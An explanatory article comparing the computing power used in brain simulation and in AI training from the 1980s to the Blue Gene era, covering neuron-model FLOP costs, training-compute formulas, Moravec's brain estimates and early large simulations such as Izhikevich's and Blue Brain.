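# Computing power for brain simulation and for AI training since the 1980s

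## What is being compared, and in what units

Brain simulation uses computers to reproduce the electrical activity of nerve cells and the signals that pass between them. Training an artificial neural network, the method behind present-day AI, means adjusting a very large set of numbers until a program gets good at predicting text, recognising images or playing a game. The two fields share some vocabulary (neurons, networks, learning), and since the 1980s both have relied on the same increasingly powerful processors and supercomputers. A neuroscientist wants a model that behaves like part of a brain because it works the same way, while an AI developer mostly wants a program that does the task.

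The histories of brain simulation and AI training are hard to plot on one chart of computing power over time because the two fields report different measurements. Neuroscientists usually report how many neurons a model contains and how long the computer takes to simulate one second of brain activity. AI developers report the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. Converting one into the other requires assumptions that depend on what each kind of program computes.

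### What a neural simulation computes

A neuron keeps a voltage across its outer membrane. Input from other cells pushes the voltage up or down, and when it crosses a threshold the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse that reaches other neurons through contact points called synapses. A neural simulation steps this activity through time. Brette, Rudolph and colleagues, in *Simulation of networks of spiking neurons*, describe each neuron by a list of numbers X that changes in two ways:

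- dX/dt = f(X), between spikes
- X ← gᵢ(X), when a spike arrives through synapse i

The first rule describes how the voltage drifts smoothly, and the second describes how it jumps when a spike arrives. Most simulators apply both rules at fixed time steps. At each step, the program updates all the neurons, checks which ones have crossed the threshold, and delivers their spikes to the target neurons. NEST, a widely used open-source simulator, typically uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so simulating one second of brain time takes 10,000 steps.

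A machine with many processors needs an extra phase between updating and delivering, to send each spike to whichever processor holds its target. Real spikes take time to arrive, so processors don't have to swap them at every tick, only as often as the shortest delay in the network. In the NEST tests reported in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck* (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021), that was every 1.5 milliseconds.

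An event-driven simulation instead updates a neuron only when it receives or sends a spike. This can save a lot of computation when neurons fire rarely, but it is harder to program and suits some neuron models much better than others.

### What one neuron costs

The usual unit of work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. In *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*, Izhikevich (2004) counted the FLOP each popular neuron model needs per simulated millisecond, and later estimates rely heavily on that count.

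Of the four neuron models described here, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron needs the least computation. It treats the membrane as a leaky capacitor whose voltage rises with input, decays back towards rest, and resets after a spike. It is a point neuron, meaning that it has no spatial shape. The Izhikevich model is also a point neuron, but it has a second variable for recovery after a spike, which lets it fire in bursts and other patterns that the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron cannot produce. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, based on experiments on squid nerve published in 1952, tracks the opening and closing of the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane. A multi-compartment neuron divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage and often its own channels, so the branches can behave differently from the cell body.

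Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, give ranges where Izhikevich gave single numbers:

| Model | What it tracks | FLOP per simulated ms (Izhikevich) | Range (Zanichelli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | One voltage | 4, plus one comparison (1 ms step) | 4–40 |
| Izhikevich | Voltage and recovery | 13 (1 ms step) | 10–40; hundreds or thousands at high accuracy |
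| Hodgkin-Huxley, one compartment | Voltage and three channel variables | 1,200 (0.1 ms step) | A few hundred to well over 1,000 |
| Multi-compartment | The above, for each segment | Not counted | Grows with the number of segments |

Five Hodgkin-Huxley compartments would come to roughly 6,000 FLOP per millisecond by simple multiplication. Detailed models can have hundreds or thousands of compartments.

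The time steps in the table strongly affect the comparison between models. The famous 300-fold gap in computation between integrate-and-fire and Hodgkin-Huxley is measured with a 1 ms step for the first and a 0.1 ms step for the second. With a 0.1 ms step for both, the gap shrinks to about 30-fold. In 2014 Skocik and Long, in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*, worked out the step each model needs for an accurate answer. They concluded that Hodgkin-Huxley and Izhikevich neurons need about the same amount of computation, and that integrate-and-fire still needs the least. Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2020) trace three widely held beliefs back to the 2004 count, including that Hodgkin-Huxley takes too much computation to be practical. The per-neuron figures are probably accurate only to within a factor of ten or so.

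Run time depends on more than the number of FLOP. *Telling neuronal apples from oranges* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2019) uses a mathematical model of simulator performance to predict that, on a small cluster, a simple point-neuron network runs about 10,000 times faster than one with realistically shaped cells. On a large cluster, the predicted advantage can fall below tenfold because communication between machines takes up much of the run time for both networks.

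### Why synapses usually dominate

A neuron in the mammalian brain has thousands of synapses, so a single spike sets off thousands of deliveries. Each delivery is a synaptic event. If N neurons fire F times a second and each has p outgoing synapses, one second of brain time contains N × p × F synaptic events. For a clock-driven simulation, Brette and colleagues add the cost of updating neurons to get a total per biological second of

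c_U × N/dt + c_P × F × N × p

where dt is the time step, c_U the cost of one neuron update and c_P the cost of one delivery.

Take a million integrate-and-fire neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing at 5 Hz, for one second at 0.1 ms steps:

- A million neurons × 10,000 steps is 10¹⁰ updates. At 4 FLOP each, that is 4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP.
- A million neurons × 5 spikes × 1,000 synapses is 5 × 10⁹ synaptic events. At one addition each, that is 5 × 10⁹ FLOP.

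The total is 4.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, and neurons account for nearly nine-tenths of it, which seems to contradict the usual claim about synapses. Brette and colleagues also expect neuron updates to take more computation than synapses in a cortical case with 10,000 synapses per neuron firing at 1 Hz, so the result isn't just an artifact of the round numbers used here.

Memory access reverses the result. The numbers describing the neurons can be stored side by side and read in order, but the thousand targets of a spike are scattered, so for each delivery the processor has to fetch data from an unpredictable place and wait for it. If each fetch held up one processor core for 100 nanoseconds, the 5 billion events would take 500 seconds, while the neuron arithmetic, at 10 billion FLOP per second, would take 4. Real programs avoid much of this wait by overlapping fetches and sharing them among cores, and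 Pronold and colleagues cut total simulation time by up to half with such techniques. Even so, spike delivery took up most of the run time in their tests until the network was spread over more than 512 processes, when communication took about as long. Cremonesi and Schürmann likewise put synaptic events at over 60% of run time for their simplest point-neuron model.

Some synapse models also require a lot of arithmetic. If every synapse has its own changing state and the program updates all of them at every step, the worked example needs 10⁹ synapses × 10,000 steps, or 10¹³ synapse updates, a thousand times the number of neuron updates. Updating a synapse only when a spike passes through it reduces the count to 5 × 10⁹. When many synapses on a neuron decay in the same linear way, one shared variable can represent them all. This method fails for some biologically important synapses, such as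 those that saturate.

The PD14 model, a real network dating from 2014, provides a useful check on all this. It covers the circuitry under one square millimetre of cortex, with about 100,000 integrate-and-fire neurons and on the order of a billion synapses. Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025), in *Constructive community race*, report that ten seconds of its activity contains about 2.47 million spikes and 9.6 billion synaptic events. By the method above, one second of activity needs about 5 × 10⁹ FLOP. In a 2018 test, twelve computers with two server processors each took about 2.5 seconds to simulate it. The cluster therefore performed roughly 2 billion useful operations a second, a tiny fraction of what 24 such processors can do on work that suits them better. The true count may be several times higher, since the model's synapses need some arithmetic of their own, but still far below what the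 processors can do.

### What training an AI model computes

A language model is a long calculation containing P adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers feed it text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model predicts what comes next (the forward pass). The training program then measures the error and works backwards through the calculation to find how each parameter should change (the backward pass).

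In the forward pass each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP per token. The backward pass costs about twice as much, 4 FLOP. With D training tokens the total, the training compute, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) used this estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, which has become the standard approximation. It holds for dense models, in which every parameter is used for every token, and it leaves out a term that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. Studies also differ in which parameters they count. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embedding parameters, the tables that turn tokens and their positions into numbers, but the later Chinchilla study of the same question included them, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains.

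The European Commission (2025) uses the formula in its guidelines for companies that must estimate training compute under the EU's AI Act. In one worked example, a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens takes 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. In another, a smaller model with 600 million parameters takes more compute, 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, because it is trained on 36 trillion tokens.

The guidelines also allow a second route, from the hardware:

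C = N × L × H × U

The total number of operations is N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H the theoretical top speed of one chip, and U the fraction of that speed the program achieves. For an image generator that used 200,000 chip-hours on chips with a top speed of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, with U assumed to be 50%, the total is about 10²³ FLOP.

Both routes leave things out. The European Commission does not ask companies to count the computing they use for evaluating a model or for failed experiments whose results they discard. A model's training compute is therefore less than the total its developer used to produce it. The Commission also treats all operations equally whatever their numerical precision, so a 16-bit multiplication counts the same as a 64-bit one.

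### Rates, totals and speeds

In the hardware formula, H is a rate, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), and C is a total, in FLOP. People mix up the two, and inconsistent abbreviations add to the confusion. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) uses "FLOPs" for totals, while Zanichelli and colleagues use "FLOPS" for rates. A machine that sustains 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for a day performs 8.6 × 10²² FLOP, slightly more than the 3.8-billion-parameter model needed. A machine a hundred times slower could reach the same total in a hundred days, if it had enough memory.

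H is also peak performance, the speed a chip could reach in theory. Multiplying it by U gives sustained performance, the speed a program achieves in practice. The gap may be a factor of two for AI training, as in the Commission's example, but it was far larger for the PD14 runs. A chart of peak speeds therefore overstates practical speed more for brain simulation than for AI training.

Neuroscientists measure simulation speed by the real-time factor, which is computing time divided by the biological time simulated. A factor of 10 means the computer needs ten seconds for each second of brain activity, and a factor below 1 means it runs faster than the brain. Speedup, a different measure, is how much faster a program runs on many processors than on one. When the PD14 network first appeared, one simulated second took several minutes, a real-time factor in the hundreds. By 2023 the best result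 in the comparison by Senk and colleagues was 0.05, on hardware tailored to the job. The network was the same size throughout, so a chart of neuron counts would not show this improvement.

A simulation's neuron count alone can overstate what it achieved. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) mentions a simulation with about as many neurons as a human brain that ran 120 times slower than real time.

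The distinction between running a model and fitting it to data is the easiest to overlook. Training compute is the computation used for fitting, whereas the figures for neural simulation given above cover only running a model whose parameters are already chosen. Once trained, the 3.8-billion-parameter language model needs only about 7.6 × 10⁹ FLOP per token to run, roughly a ten-trillionth of its training compute. Brain models need fitting as well, which can take a lot of computation, but brain modellers hardly report how much, even though this is the number AI developers report most carefully. Zanichelli and colleagues found the amount too variable and too poorly documented to estimate.

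### Simulation and emulation

Neuroscientists usually call any program that steps model neurons through time a simulation. Writers on whole-brain emulation use the word more narrowly. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined a simulation as matching a system's outputs, and an emulation as matching them by reproducing their internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues adopt these definitions.

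A language model trained on a person's diary may imitate the writer's style very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, though, it will probably make something up, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

Under this scheme, a neural simulation needs more than a large number of neurons to count as an emulation. The million-neuron network above would not emulate any brain if it were wired at random. No existing model meets Schons's standard for a biologically faithful emulation, which requires a verified wiring diagram of the whole brain, multi-compartment neurons, connections that grow and disappear, chemical signalling and a virtual body.

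### Three disputes

FLOP/s is the obvious common unit, and a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy used it to estimate how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's abilities. But the answer depends on how much biological detail matters, which nobody knows. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for running a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s. For simple neurons, as PD14 shows, arithmetic may not be what limits the simulation. Synaptic events per second would describe the work better, but artificial networks have no exact equivalent.

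Another disagreement is over how to count machines missing from the record. Long-run charts of computing power tend to rely on the TOP500, a public ranking of supercomputers, and the clusters that companies build for AI typically do not appear on it. Leaving these clusters out biases the chart in a known way, while adding them means using theoretical peak speeds that no public test has confirmed.

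Computing power seems much more closely tied to results in AI than in brain simulation. Sceptics of brain emulation cite the worm *C. elegans*. It has about 300 neurons, and researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, but there is still no convincing digital worm. Computing power can't be the obstacle, because a modern laptop can comfortably run a model the size of an insect brain. Schons replies that the data are much richer now than when the big brain projects began, which may well be right but doesn't bear on hardware. Even in AI, Sevilla and colleagues name compute as one of three basic inputs, alongside data and better algorithms, and they chose to study it because it is the easiest to measure.

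## 1980 to 2004: small models and the first forecasts from raw computing power

In 1956, IBM researchers simulated 512 neurons in what IBM (2008) calls the first large-scale simulation of the cortex. Thirty years later, detailed models of brain tissue still had only a few hundred to about 10,000 neurons. Much of the extra computing power was used to simulate each cell in more detail, because neuroscientists wanted to check a model's voltages against recordings from real tissue.

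### Models of the hippocampus and the olfactory cortex

Roger Traub, a researcher at IBM, modelled the hippocampus, which plays a part in memory and in some forms of epilepsy. His work centred on the CA3 region, whose main cells excite one another. According to the review *Recurrent synapses and circuits in the CA3 region of the hippocampus*, simulations that Traub and Robert Wong published in 1982 and 1983 showed how this mutual excitation could produce sudden bursts across a whole population of cells when inhibition fails. They also helped explain the odd experimental finding that stimulating a single cell could set off a burst in a much larger group.

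By the end of the decade the model had grown to as many as 9,900 cells of three types, with branches and several kinds of ion channel. *Collective oscillations in the CA3 region of the guinea pig hippocampal slice* describes two kinds of activity in the model that also occur in real slices. With inhibition blocked, the cells burst together at a low rate, as in epilepsy. With inhibition working, the population had a weak rhythm that no individual cell followed, which modelling one neuron at a time could not have revealed. *Model of the Origin of Rhythmic Population Oscillations in the Hippocampal Slice* explains that on each beat a few cells fire while most of the others only receive input, so the population's rhythm is faster than any one cell's firing.

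Tech Monitor reported that an IBM 3090 mainframe with vector hardware needed several hours to simulate a few seconds of activity in 10,000 cells. If three seconds of activity took four hours, for example, the simulation would have run 4,800 times slower than real time.

Traub, Wong and colleagues added further detail in *A Model of a CA3 Hippocampal Pyramidal Neuron Incorporating Voltage-Clamp Data* (1991), which divided a single cell into 19 compartments, each with up to six kinds of active channel. *Intrinsic and network rhythmogenesis in a reduced Traub model for CA3 neurons* (1994) cut this to two compartments and eight variables. The smaller model still switched from bursting to steady spiking as the current injected into the cell body rose, so at least that behaviour did not require most of the 19 compartments.

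At Caltech, Matthew Wilson and James Bower modelled the piriform cortex, which processes smells, on a much cheaper machine. Their model in *A Computer Simulation of Olfactory Cortex With Functional Implications for Storage* had 300 cortical neurons and 100 input fibres, while the same region in a rat has about a million neurons. A Sun 3/260 workstation with 8 megabytes of memory took three minutes to simulate 200 milliseconds, which is 900 times slower than real time.

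Even this small network could learn. Wilson and Bower let some synapses strengthen or weaken with activity, then trained it on one "smell", a pattern on 10 of the 100 input fibres. Before training, silencing five of those fibres changed the network's response by 44%. After one second of simulated training, which would have taken the workstation about 15 minutes, silencing five changed it by only 20%.

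Wilson and Bower's next model, in *Computer Simulation of Oscillatory Behavior in Cerebral Cortical Networks*, used 1,125 cells to represent the many millions in a 10 by 6 millimetre patch of cortex. They adapted it to the visual cortex, where experimenters had recently found distant cells firing in step at 30 to 60 Hz. When they removed all connections longer than 1 millimetre, each site kept oscillating, but the sites were no longer synchronized. Allowing connections of up to 2 millimetres restored the synchrony. About a thousand model cells were enough for an experiment that would be very hard to do in an animal.

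A faster computer would have allowed more cells, but modellers still wouldn't have known how to connect them. Tebbutt (1990), in a MacUser column, quotes Traub as saying that if the wiring had a structure, "we don't have the tools to see it." Modellers could also simulate more neurons by simplifying them. Claverol, Brown and Chad (2002), in *A large-scale simulation of the piriform cortex by a cell automaton-based network*, reached about 100,000 units by replacing the biophysics with a highly abstract neuron that switches between a few states. That is roughly 90 times as many as Wilson and Bower's 1,125 cells, but comparing the counts is misleading because the two models' cells have little in common.

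At first, most groups wrote their own code. From the late 1980s, two general-purpose simulators, GENESIS and NEURON, let researchers describe cells and connections without programming the numerical methods each time. Wilson and Bower's piriform model became a GENESIS program, and NCBS's *Tutorial 7* uses a version with 135 cells of each type. Both simulators stayed in use, and Beeman, Yu and Crone (2019) used the parallel version of GENESIS in *Studying evoked potentials in large cortical networks with PGENESIS 2.4*.

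*Enabling Large-Scale Simulations With the GENESIS Neuronal Simulator* cites a later NEURON model of the rat hippocampus with about 800,000 neurons, averaging 700 compartments each. Simulating one second of activity took 4.5 hours on 4,096 processor cores, a real-time factor of 16,200. That is probably slower, relative to biology, than Traub's mainframe. Researchers had used the extra computing power for a bigger and more detailed model, so real-time factors alone don't reflect the improvement in hardware.

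### AI systems of the same years

Neural networks that learned practical tasks were also small. NETtalk (1987), by Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg, learned to pronounce English text. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. LeNet, from Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs, read handwritten digits. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per training example gives a rough training compute for each:

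| System | Size | Training | Approximate FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| NETtalk | 18,629 weights | 50,000 words, or some 250,000 letters | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| TD-Gammon 2.1 | About 16,000 weights | 1.5 million games | 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ |
| LeNet-5 (1998) | 340,000 connections sharing 60,000 parameters | 20 passes through 60,000 images | 2.5 × 10¹² |

LeNet-5 applies the same weights at many places in an image, so its compute estimate must be based on the number of connections instead of parameters. TD-Gammon's range is wide because the program also had to evaluate every legal move before choosing one. The learning updates alone took about 8 × 10¹² FLOP, and evaluating about 20 candidate moves per turn makes the total several times higher.

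Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to 19 milestone systems from 1952 to 2010. In it, training compute rises from 3 × 10⁴ to 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, doubling about every 21 months, with a plausible range of 17 to 29. That is close to Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a given area of chip doubles roughly every two years. The trend line passes through about 3 × 10¹⁰ FLOP in 1987 and 2 × 10¹² in 1998, very near NETtalk and LeNet-5, but those two are probably among the 19 systems, so the match is mostly a check on the arithmetic. TD-Gammon is well above the line. With only 19 systems over 58 years, a different choice of milestones could easily change the slope.

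In 1987 the two fields were working at a similar scale. Wilson and Bower used a Sun-3 workstation, and a typical Sun-3 ran about a million instructions per second (1 MIPS), according to the roboticist Hans Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). At that speed, simulating one second of olfactory cortex took about 9 × 10⁸ instructions. If one instruction counts as roughly one FLOP, training NETtalk took about as much computation as simulating half a minute of a 300-neuron cortex.

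### Deep Blue

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match, having lost to him the year before. This was the most famous AI result of the period, and it involved hardly any training. Deep Blue combined a parallel computer with hundreds of chips that could only process chess positions, a design that goes back to Ken Thompson's Belle machine of the 1970s. It examined 200 million positions a second and looked an average of fourteen half-moves ahead. Its developers tuned the rules for scoring positions with help from grandmasters.

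Moravec calculated that a general-purpose computer would need about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess, because chess programs on such machines used about 16,000 instructions per position and Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second. For anything other than chess, Deep Blue had only about 1,000 MIPS.

Deep Blue did the equivalent of almost 6 × 10¹⁴ instructions in the roughly three minutes a player has per move at tournament pace. That is more than the 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP that Sevilla and colleagues' trend gives for an entire training run in 2010. A chart of training compute would omit this work because Deep Blue did it while playing. Faster hardware clearly mattered in computer chess. Moravec credits forty years of progress to a handful of good ideas, better scoring and opening libraries, and especially a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences that machines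 could explore.

### Moravec's estimate

Moravec wanted to know when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI in general. He began with the retina, because neuroscientists understood it unusually well and robot-vision programs did a similar job. The 1998 version of his calculation goes like this:

- The human retina sends signals down about a million nerve fibres, each reporting an edge or some motion in one patch of the image. It processes about ten such images a second.
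- A well-written vision program needs about 100 instructions for one edge or motion detection.
- A million detections × 100 instructions × 10 images is 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
- The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec then extrapolated the price of computing. By his data, the power of a typical computer had doubled every two years after World War II, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. He assumed that humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. At the rate of the 1990s, they would reach that price in the 2020s.

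This was one of several versions. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, looks back over three decades of them:

| When | Operations per second for a brain | Method | Expected hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | Counting switching events in the brain | About ten years, with an Apollo-scale programme |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | Retina, scaled up by number of neurons | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
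| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | Retina, scaled up by volume | A $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

The last figure is ten times the one before it because it uses volume instead of neuron count, on the grounds that brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expresses the middle figure in hardware of the time, estimating that one Cray-2 supercomputer could match a retina and ten thousand could match a brain.

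Moravec offered two checks on his 1998 estimate of the brain's computing power. The first was Deep Blue, which ran at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, so their near-equal match supported the estimate. But he had no separate evidence for that fraction. If Deep Blue had needed ten times the power, a third would have sounded plausible too. The second check compared memory with computing power. With one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, a brain holds 100 million megabytes, or one megabyte per MIPS, the same ratio that computers had kept for decades. This was not much of a test, since nobody knew whether a synapse stores one byte.

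Moravec counted only the work of producing the retina's output, so his figure is not an estimate of what brain simulation needs. Solving for the internal electrical state of each cell takes far more computing. In an April 1985 Byte magazine passage, quoted in a Physics Forums thread with the same title as Moravec's paper, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, John Stevens writes that simulating a single retinal cell in this way for 10 milliseconds would take a Cray at least several minutes. At three minutes per cell, simulating ten million cells in real time would need more than a hundred billion Crays, compared with the one Moravec needed.

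Moravec's brain figure also allows only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, while Wilson and Bower's workstation used about 3 million. Moravec said that 1,000 was probably too few to simulate an actual neuron. He meant the figure for efficient programs that do the job of a thousand neurons at once.

### Did slow computers hold AI back?

If matching the brain took 100 million MIPS, it was no surprise that AI had disappointed. Moravec claimed that the computing power available to individual AI programs had stayed at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, while computers became 100,000 times more powerful. Budgets shrank as quickly as computing got cheaper. *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* describes AI researchers moving from $10 million machines in the 1960s to $1 million machines in the 1970s, then to $100,000 minicomputers and $10,000 workstations in the 1980s.

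After 1990, spending per machine could hardly fall further, and computing power began to double every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Programs started to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. At Carnegie Mellon, Moravec's university, the 1992 program Sphinx II could transcribe any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It used a 15-MIPS workstation and 100 MIPS of signal-processing hardware.

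This is compatible with Sevilla and colleagues' trend, in which training compute grew more than a hundred-thousand-fold over the same thirty years. Researchers could train bigger systems on equally slow machines by waiting longer. At a million operations a second, a system at the 1952 end of the trend would have trained in a thirtieth of a second, and NETtalk in about eight hours. Once training takes months, waiting even longer becomes impractical, and further growth requires more hardware.

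The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked whose computing power determines progress in AI. If it were the power each researcher had, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with a toy model in which a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough power for human-level AI in year 20, while ten researchers with the whole budget would have it in year 14. But he doubted that ten people could do enough trial and error in that time. His reply concedes quite a lot, because it means progress is limited by the number of experiments as well as the speed of each one.

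Hanson also asked whether progress in chess, vision and speech, where results had followed hardware, said much about the rest of AI. This was harder to answer, because many AI researchers had avoided those fields, which looked limited by processing power, and worked instead on problems that they thought depended on how much a program knew. Progress in the former says little about the latter. Moravec answered that the pioneers had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only conscious thought, and that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs both speed and terabytes of knowledge, but he never showed that faster machines would supply the knowledge.

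Moravec had a better answer to the objection that AI researchers already had fast computers. Some laboratories owned a Connection Machine, which had thousands of small processors. He had spent a sabbatical trying to fit a robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors. The processors were slow to exchange data, so he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work from the machine, compared with 20 MIPS from the workstation on his desk.

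Other commentators questioned the brain estimate. Anders Sandberg, who later co-wrote the 2008 definitions of simulation and emulation, doubted that the retina, a flat and highly specialised tissue, could represent the dense three-dimensional cortex. Sandberg also noted that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure was too low. But scaling by that ratio gives 1 to 10 million MIPS, which is lower than Moravec's figure. Sandberg separately counted signals between groups of cortical neurons and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Reasonable methods thus disagreed by a factor of up to 10,000, and later estimates of the brain's FLOP/s have not resolved the disagreement.

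Włodzisław Duch, who worked on neural networks, thought the emphasis on speed was misplaced. Japan's Fifth Generation project had also advertised its machines by speed, in logical inferences per second, and had achieved little. Duch pointed out that brain modellers faced a similar problem, because they could simulate a few spiking neurons well or many neurons crudely, and the crude ones couldn't do the same job.

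### How the forecast turned out

The hardware forecasts were fairly accurate. In 1988 Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010. Virginia Tech reached that speed several years before 2010, with 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million in total.

Grace (2015) checked Moravec's 1998 forecast for the research group AI Impacts. She converted his 100 million MIPS to about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and found that prices were close to his curve. Moravec had written in 2009 that cost reductions had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for a slowdown. In 2020 Nvidia released a $699 graphics card, the RTX 3080, with a peak speed of about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, so by her conversion the forecast came true at the start of the 2020s. That speed is a theoretical peak on highly parallel arithmetic,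 whereas Moravec's MIPS came from benchmarks of ordinary programs. The card also has only 10 gigabytes of memory, about a ten-thousandth of the 100 million megabytes he thought a brain needed. He had expected memory to keep pace with speed, but on cheap machines it fell far behind.

Moravec's forecasts for AI were less accurate. In 1991 he expected "universal robots" that could clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals to arrive between about 2000 and 2010. He thought they would need a billion operations per second. By 2009 he put a home computer at 10,000 MIPS, ten times that requirement, but nobody was selling such a robot. Grace calculated in 2015 that hardware matching his estimate of the brain's computing power cost about $3 an hour to run. She wrote that the robot revolution should already have begun if the estimate was right and hardware mattered far more than software. It hadn't, so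 at least one of those assumptions was wrong.

Moravec didn't always expect intelligence to arrive at the same time as the hardware. *Rise of the Robots* predicts that robots running 100 trillion instructions per second would start to rival people by 2050, well after his date for the computers. He also expected machines to master perception and movement before they reasoned like humans. In the 2020s the order was closer to the reverse, with AI becoming very good at mathematics and programming while household robots remained rare.

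He was also wrong about who would pay. When another commentator, David Villa, asked why nobody would spend $20 million on a machine for human-level AI, Moravec answered that it would take hundreds of millions and that too few people thought it worthwhile. He preferred to wait for cheap computers. AI companies later spent far more than that on their clusters, largely because they needed them for training, which his brain estimate did not cover. He partly anticipated this in 1998, when he suggested that factories might train robots' software on supercomputers a thousand times as powerful as the machines inside the robots. For a robot with his 10¹⁴ operations per second, a year of training on such a supercomputer would take 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about four times the 2022 level of Sevilla and colleagues' trend for the largest AI models.

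## 2005 to 2011: Blue Gene simulations and the 2008 brain emulation roadmap

On 27 October 2005 Eugene Izhikevich finished a simulation with 100 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, using 27 ordinary processors. Three years earlier, a model with 100,000 highly abstract units was still considered large. Over the next few years, teams using IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers announced a series of simulations with large neuron counts, and two researchers at Oxford extrapolated the growth of such machines to estimate when one could emulate a human brain.

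### A human-sized count on 27 processors

According to Izhikevich's account, reposted on a blog as *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, the model had almost 10¹⁵ synapses. It represented a sheet of cortex 300 millimetres on each side, plus parts of the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex. The network produced alpha and gamma rhythms, oscillations that also occur in real brains. Simulating one second of activity took 50 days, about 4.3 million times as long as real time.

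Even at one byte each, 10¹⁵ synapses would fill a petabyte of memory, far more than a cluster of that size could hold. As Sandberg and Bostrom explain in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Izhikevich's program generated each neuron's connections whenever it needed them instead of storing them. A random-number generator restarted from the same seed, for instance, produces the same list of targets every time.

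A synapse with no permanent place in memory can't keep a changed strength, so the network can't learn. Izhikevich's human-sized model had the same anatomy as a smaller one but no plasticity, according to a description of his work reposted as *large brain simulations*. Sandberg and Bostrom considered the method poorly suited to emulation, which needs the connections of a particular brain.

The run time is plausible. Twenty-seven processors at 3 GHz go through about 3.5 × 10¹⁷ clock cycles in 50 days. If the neurons fired once a second on average, that allows 350 cycles for each synaptic event. Anyone with a small cluster and enough time could therefore have simulated as many neurons as a human brain has in 2005, so the neuron count is a poor measure of the hardware.

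### Blue Brain

IBM and the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne (EPFL) had taken nearly the opposite approach a few months earlier. Their Blue Brain project set out to model a small piece of rat cortex in great detail. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) dates the project to 1 July 2005. Henry Markram, a neuroscientist known for experiments on how the timing of spikes changes synapses, led it. IBM wanted to show off Blue Gene/L, then the world's fastest type of supercomputer.

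Computerwoche's *Blue brain power* reports that EPFL's machine arrived in July and ran its first simulation in August, simulating 25,000 simple neurons in 60 seconds. Previously, networks of 1,000 neurons had taken weeks on a cluster. The goal was to simulate a cortical column, a cylinder of tissue with about 10,000 neurons and 100 million synapses. The machine had a peak speed of 2.2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s and 8,192 processors, almost one for every neuron in the column.

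Blue Brain's neurons needed that much computing because each had hundreds of compartments. Markram's group measured the electrical behaviour of many types of cortical neuron in slices of rat brain and built a model of each type. Detailed cells suit parallel machines because the processors spend most of their time on arithmetic and relatively little on exchanging spikes. In *Parallel network simulations with NEURON*, a test with 40,000 realistic cells on 2,000 processors took 9.8 seconds of calculation and 1.3 seconds of communication.

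The wiring was much less certain than the cells. Nobody had a connectome of the cortex, a map of which neurons connect to which. In *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a book excerpt published by Scientific American, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung explains that Markram relied on Peters' rule, which says that wherever the branches of two neurons touch, a synapse forms with some fixed probability. Experimenters had already found violations of the rule, and Seung expected many more.

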